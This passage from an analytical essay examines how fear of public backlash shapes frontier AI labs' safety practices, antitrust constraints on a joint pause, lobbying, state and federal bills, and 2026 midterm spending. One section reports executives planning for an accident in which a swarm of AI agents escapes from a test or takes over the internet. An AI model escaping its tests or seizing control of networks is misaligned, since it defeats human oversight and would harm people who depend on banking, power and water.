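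If Amodei is right, competition for researchers has produced some of the safety pressure that the four-step argument attributes to fear of regulation. This pressure takes little effort and needs no agreement between companies. A lab also gains from it immediately, which reduces the incentive to free-ride. But the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he has an obvious interest in that account because he also uses it to justify running a company at the frontier. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead rival companies about how much recruits care about it. Competition for researchers also favours practices that look good to job candidates, which may not be the ones that prevent accidents.

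Speakers had reasons to choose their words, so their statements in the table do not rule out a hidden fear of backlash. A researcher who criticises a competitor will sound more sincere talking about chemical weapons than about the risk of regulation to his employer, and Barak felt the need to deny that he was competing at all. Executives have privately discussed a public revolt. But fear of backlash is not needed to explain these episodes, because the people involved described other fears and often had other incentives.

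### What competition law allows

The strongest forms of peer pressure would require the labs to act together, and American antitrust law makes that risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead argues that a joint pause might count as one, because it takes the form of a promise among rivals to stop developing and selling a product.

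The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger.

- If each lab decides for itself, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.
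- If the labs sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could condemn it without hearing why they did it.

Features that would make a pause work, such as a duty to notify the other companies and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never dealt with them. A lab's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who could sue even if federal officials chose not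 to.

Antitrust law explains some of the gaps in the table. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it expected it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and its lawyers may have had good reason to advise against making that a formal agreement. A joint refusal to sell computing power to a careless lab, or to buy from it, could also violate Section 1 as a boycott. The law does not stop a company from criticising a rival, publishing what it finds in a rival's model or opening itself to evaluators, which is mostly what the labs have done. It also does not explain why four of them weakened promises that each had made alone.

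Governments could remove much of the legal obstacle to coordination. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions have asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead prefers narrow protection, so that companies could not use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, since companies that obey a legal mandate are not conspiring. In November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and he has acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. The labs would therefore need government help to restrain themselves jointly, even though they supposedly fear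 government intervention.

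## How do AI companies use the fear of backlash in lobbying and planning?

The best evidence that AI companies privately fear a backlash is Curi's October 2026 Axios report that executives at several labs, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were planning for a revolt after a major accident. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It might start if a swarm of agents escaped from a test or a criminal found a new use for a model already on sale. Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months, or about April to October 2027.

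Curi's story relies mostly on unnamed people and does not identify the planners or describe any single exercise. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios" but said the company did not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The forecast is weaker evidence than the planning because some insiders may have been repeating Dario Amodei, who a month earlier had used the same span of six to twelve months in his warning about a swarm taking over the internet. Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, called Amodei's idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

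The planning is mostly about Congress. Curi reported that executives know no regulation can pass now, but they are hurrying to brief members because they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. The planners assumed that Democrats, who went on to win both houses, would try to shut AI down quickly and would run into trouble. Many members of Congress understand little about the technology, the economy depends on building data centres, and anyone can already download capable models. The proposals in circulation ranged from a ban on superintelligence to a kill switch that some companies could accept. Persuading Congress to choose the kill switch over the ban would greatly benefit every lab.

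In Curi's account, no company inspects a rival, shares tests with it or threatens it. That fits the earlier model, in which a company that thinks an accident is nearly certain gains little by policing others. But Curi was asking about the day after a disaster, and people describing their plans for that day might not mention what they were doing to prevent the disaster.

Later that month, Anthropic described a similar fear, stating the first two steps of the argument more plainly than any lab had before. On 26 October it filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, which Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* summarised. The company told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI, even if its own models did no harm, could trigger "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business.

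Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company leaves out of its prospectus, while listing an unlikely risk does the company almost no harm. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, though Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The passage shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought a rival's accident could plausibly cost the company money, but not how likely or how large they thought the loss was.

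### Opposite lessons from nuclear power

Advocates and opponents of AI regulation both cite what happened to nuclear power. CNAS bases its case for acting before a disaster on Three Mile Island. Anthropic made much the same case in its 2024 warning about knee-jerk rules, but without the nuclear comparison.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew the opposite lesson. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he blamed the precautionary principle, which asks inventors to show that a technology is safe before they use it widely, for holding back civilian nuclear power. He counted this among the worst mistakes of his lifetime. On this view, the rules did the harm, and a government that regulates AI early would repeat the mistake. Andreessen has since become one of the biggest funders of the campaign against AI regulation.

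The history of nuclear power does not fully support either side. New rules did make half-built reactors more expensive after 1979, as Andreessen's argument would suggest, but the market had collapsed years earlier. The case for moderate early rules is also weakened, because the industry already had a licensing agency and hundreds of safety rules, and they did not protect it from a backlash.

California licenses each robotaxi company separately, which let it suspend Cruise alone. This is better support for acting early. An AI regulator that knew the labs individually might also be able to suspend just one after an accident. A disclosure law alone might not be enough, since it gives officials information about a company but no licence to withdraw.

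Other people draw their nuclear comparisons from weapons. Kahn answered the objection that regulation would hand victory to China by noting that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful AI might soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules than he was proposing. Neither comparison addresses Andreessen's complaint, which was about the price of power plants.

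### State bills and national rules

California's SB 1047 was an early test of what regulation the companies would accept. State senator Scott Wiener proposed the bill in 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and could have been sued if their carelessness led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After Wiener made many of them, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September. Amodei later wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about the bill because a fixed list of duties could miss the real dangers.

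Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as compliant with state rules. Newsom signed the bill the next month. Anthropic also supported the New York and Illinois laws, but it gave up little by doing so because it already published a safety framework and test results. The laws mostly required its competitors to do the same.

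OpenAI said it opposed SB 1047 because rules for frontier models should be federal. Sam Altman had asked senators in 2023 for a federal agency to license the most capable systems. On 3 June 2026, the day after President Trump signed his order on frontier models, Altman was on Capitol Hill promoting OpenAI's newest blueprint for federal oversight. Semafor reported that AI companies were lobbying Congress that day to address the patchwork of state and local laws, though a bill was unlikely to pass that year. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

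One national law makes sense because a lab sells the same model in every state, and federal agencies know more about weapons and foreign hackers than state legislators do. But federal preemption would also cancel state laws that already bind the labs, and Congress might replace them with something weaker. A company that opposes state bills and calls for a federal law that cannot pass will be bound by neither. Altman may sincerely want national rules, but until Congress is able to pass them, his position places no constraints on OpenAI.

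By mid-July three labs had published their own plans, which The Next Web compared in *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release and a single body to set the standards.

| Developer | Who would oversee frontier models | What the overseer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A federal agency, or private testers working under government supervision | Block or reverse a release |
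| Google DeepMind | A body that the industry pays for and the government supervises | Review models, voluntarily at first |
| OpenAI | An international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Use access to models and markets as leverage |

The plans came within a few weeks of the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6, and The Next Web did not think the timing was a coincidence. OpenAI and Google had opposed a state bill that included outside audits in 2024, when heavy federal intervention looked unlikely, but they proposed outside testing in 2026, when it no longer did. Fear of worse rules is only one explanation, since their views of the danger had also changed and Google's own models had not been restricted. It does explain why they wanted to help design the testing before someone else did.

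Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) was sceptical that AI companies' policy plans would lead anywhere. It cited Congress's failures on privacy and social media, and an OpenAI paper that ranged as far as tax reform and a four-day workweek. By August, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the companies were also divided over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it, so they can share a fear of bad regulation and still want incompatible laws.

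Amodei saw the public's anger partly as an opportunity. His June essay lists "a remarkable public backlash" among the reasons policymakers had become unusually willing to act. He wrote that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and rejected the view, popular in the industry, that AI needed better marketing. He feared that their concern might turn into "formless anger and violence" before anyone could direct it toward useful laws. An executive with this view has less reason than most to prevent a backlash, as long as it produces the law he wants.

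### The 2026 midterms

People at AI companies spent far more on the November elections than the companies spent on lobbying. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly double its earlier level, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost triple. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates, spent at least $117 million in total. Most of the figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV Profit.

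| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI. That goes too far, because Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition keeps Anthropic from funding races directly, though the gift may free other donors' money for them. Outsiders cannot check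 all of this. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit that can buy issue ads without naming its donors, and the other side has its own transparency problem, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

The fiercest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. His defeat in June was Leading the Future's biggest success, but also the one that lost it the most goodwill. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Pressure from a lab's own staff, which has also influenced safety commitments, hurt this anti-regulation campaign more than any rival lab's criticism had.

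Both networks then spent little on contested races in the general election. Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to these races, and campaign-finance observers told him that the PACs had realised how unpopular AI was. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch story, reports a different explanation from Leading the Future, which thought money worked better in primaries, where candidates are less well known. Both explanations may be true. Leading the Future's largest late spending backed Republican Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

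The number of winning candidates a super PAC backed is a poor measure of its influence. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which seems inconsistent with 41 victories out of 48. The two counts probably cover different races, since Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Winners may also not support the group's positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

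Supporters of AI regulation did better in the races that may matter most. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thought members of Congress would now fear voters more than AI money. But Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that a regulation bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. A network trying to block a new law therefore has to win over far fewer lawmakers than one trying to pass it.

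This spending is also the closest that people from one lab have come to paying for restraints on another. Amodei helped fund the campaigns of Public First's candidates, who favour laws that would bind both OpenAI and Anthropic. But these restraints would come through Congress, and Amodei said he wanted such laws because the technology is dangerous, not because a rival's accident would harm Anthropic.

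### Who gains from talk of danger?

Critics most often object that warnings of catastrophe help the companies that issue them. David Sacks calls Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. According to Kahn, Sacks argues that Anthropic can afford lawyers, testers and long waits for approval, while start-ups and developers of open-source models cannot. Sacks also argues that a licensing agency, which he dismisses as "a DMV for AI", would slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on.

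*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the other political side. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a more effective tactic by talking about future catastrophes so that discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms seemed small. The nuclear industry never tried this, since it always played down its risks. As evidence, he notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023 observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary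 rules.

Sacks and Kayser-Bril agree about the companies' motives, but Sacks argues that talk of danger leads to too much regulation, while Kayser-Bril argues that it leads to too little. The companies could conceivably get both, with strict tests that keep out newcomers and few rules on everyday harm, but the law would have to be written very carefully.

Kayser-Bril's example is also weaker than it looks. Elon Musk signed the moratorium letter, but Altman and Amodei did not, so their companies broke no promise by continuing. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no special duties for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them while talk of extreme risk was spreading, and the final 2024 law puts the heaviest of these duties on the most powerful models, which frontier developers make. If the industry intended its warnings to prevent regulation, they did not prevent it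 in the EU.

Amodei replied to Sacks that the rules he supports are hardest on the biggest companies. Many of them exempt developers whose revenue or training costs fall below some threshold, he wrote, or apply only to the most capable models. This is true of SB 1047 and the bills that Anthropic supported later. But such limits don't help every newcomer. Anthropic's June proposal would require testing above a threshold of computing power, so a new company with enough money to train a frontier model, but no customers yet, would face the same tests as Anthropic. Kahn accepts that large companies find regulation easier to bear, as restaurant chains do, but points out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

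How the rules are administered may matter as much as who is exempt. In July the White House was reviewing a plan for an industry-funded regulator like the one Google DeepMind proposed. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) compares such funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. The paper proposes letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but not fund anyone who decides what "safe" means. It also proposes that companies guarantee access to unreleased models, so that a lab cannot withdraw it when a test goes badly.

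### What the companies gave up

Three of the largest AI labs opposed SB 1047, even though it exempted small developers and would have imposed on large ones only duties they could afford. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in smaller companies, also opposed it. If the large labs were using fear of AI to win rules that protected them from competitors, they should have welcomed the bill, so their opposition is evidence against regulatory capture as an industry-wide strategy. It doesn't rule out the narrower charge that Anthropic, whose safety practices came closest to what the bill required, was pursuing regulatory capture.

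Anyone who accuses Anthropic of only seeking an advantage over start-ups has to explain why it accepted real drawbacks. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It had already quarrelled with an administration that controls its export licences and is a large potential customer. A company that only wanted an advantage over start-ups could have found a safer way to get one. But Anthropic's reputation for caution also attracts researchers and some customers, so it may have had commercial reasons to accept these drawbacks too.

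How much Anthropic will do alone is less clear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training a new model. No law required the delay, but it was small compared with the restraint Amodei was asking Congress to impose on everyone.

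OpenAI's setbacks have come mainly from its own failures. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held some of its largest runs for longer. It did not have to give up anything to call for national rules. Google DeepMind's proposed regulator would place little burden on the company while reviews remained voluntary, but much more if a bad review could keep a model off the American market.

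Consumer advocates think the companies should show their sincerity by supporting binding law. When AI companies published an open letter asking the government for urgent help with AI's dangers, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told Common Dreams that a threat serious enough to justify the request was serious enough for "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability". Anthropic's proposal would provide most of this, and Altman's would provide some. But the industry's largest known midterm contributions came from people who wanted the lightest rules. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million.
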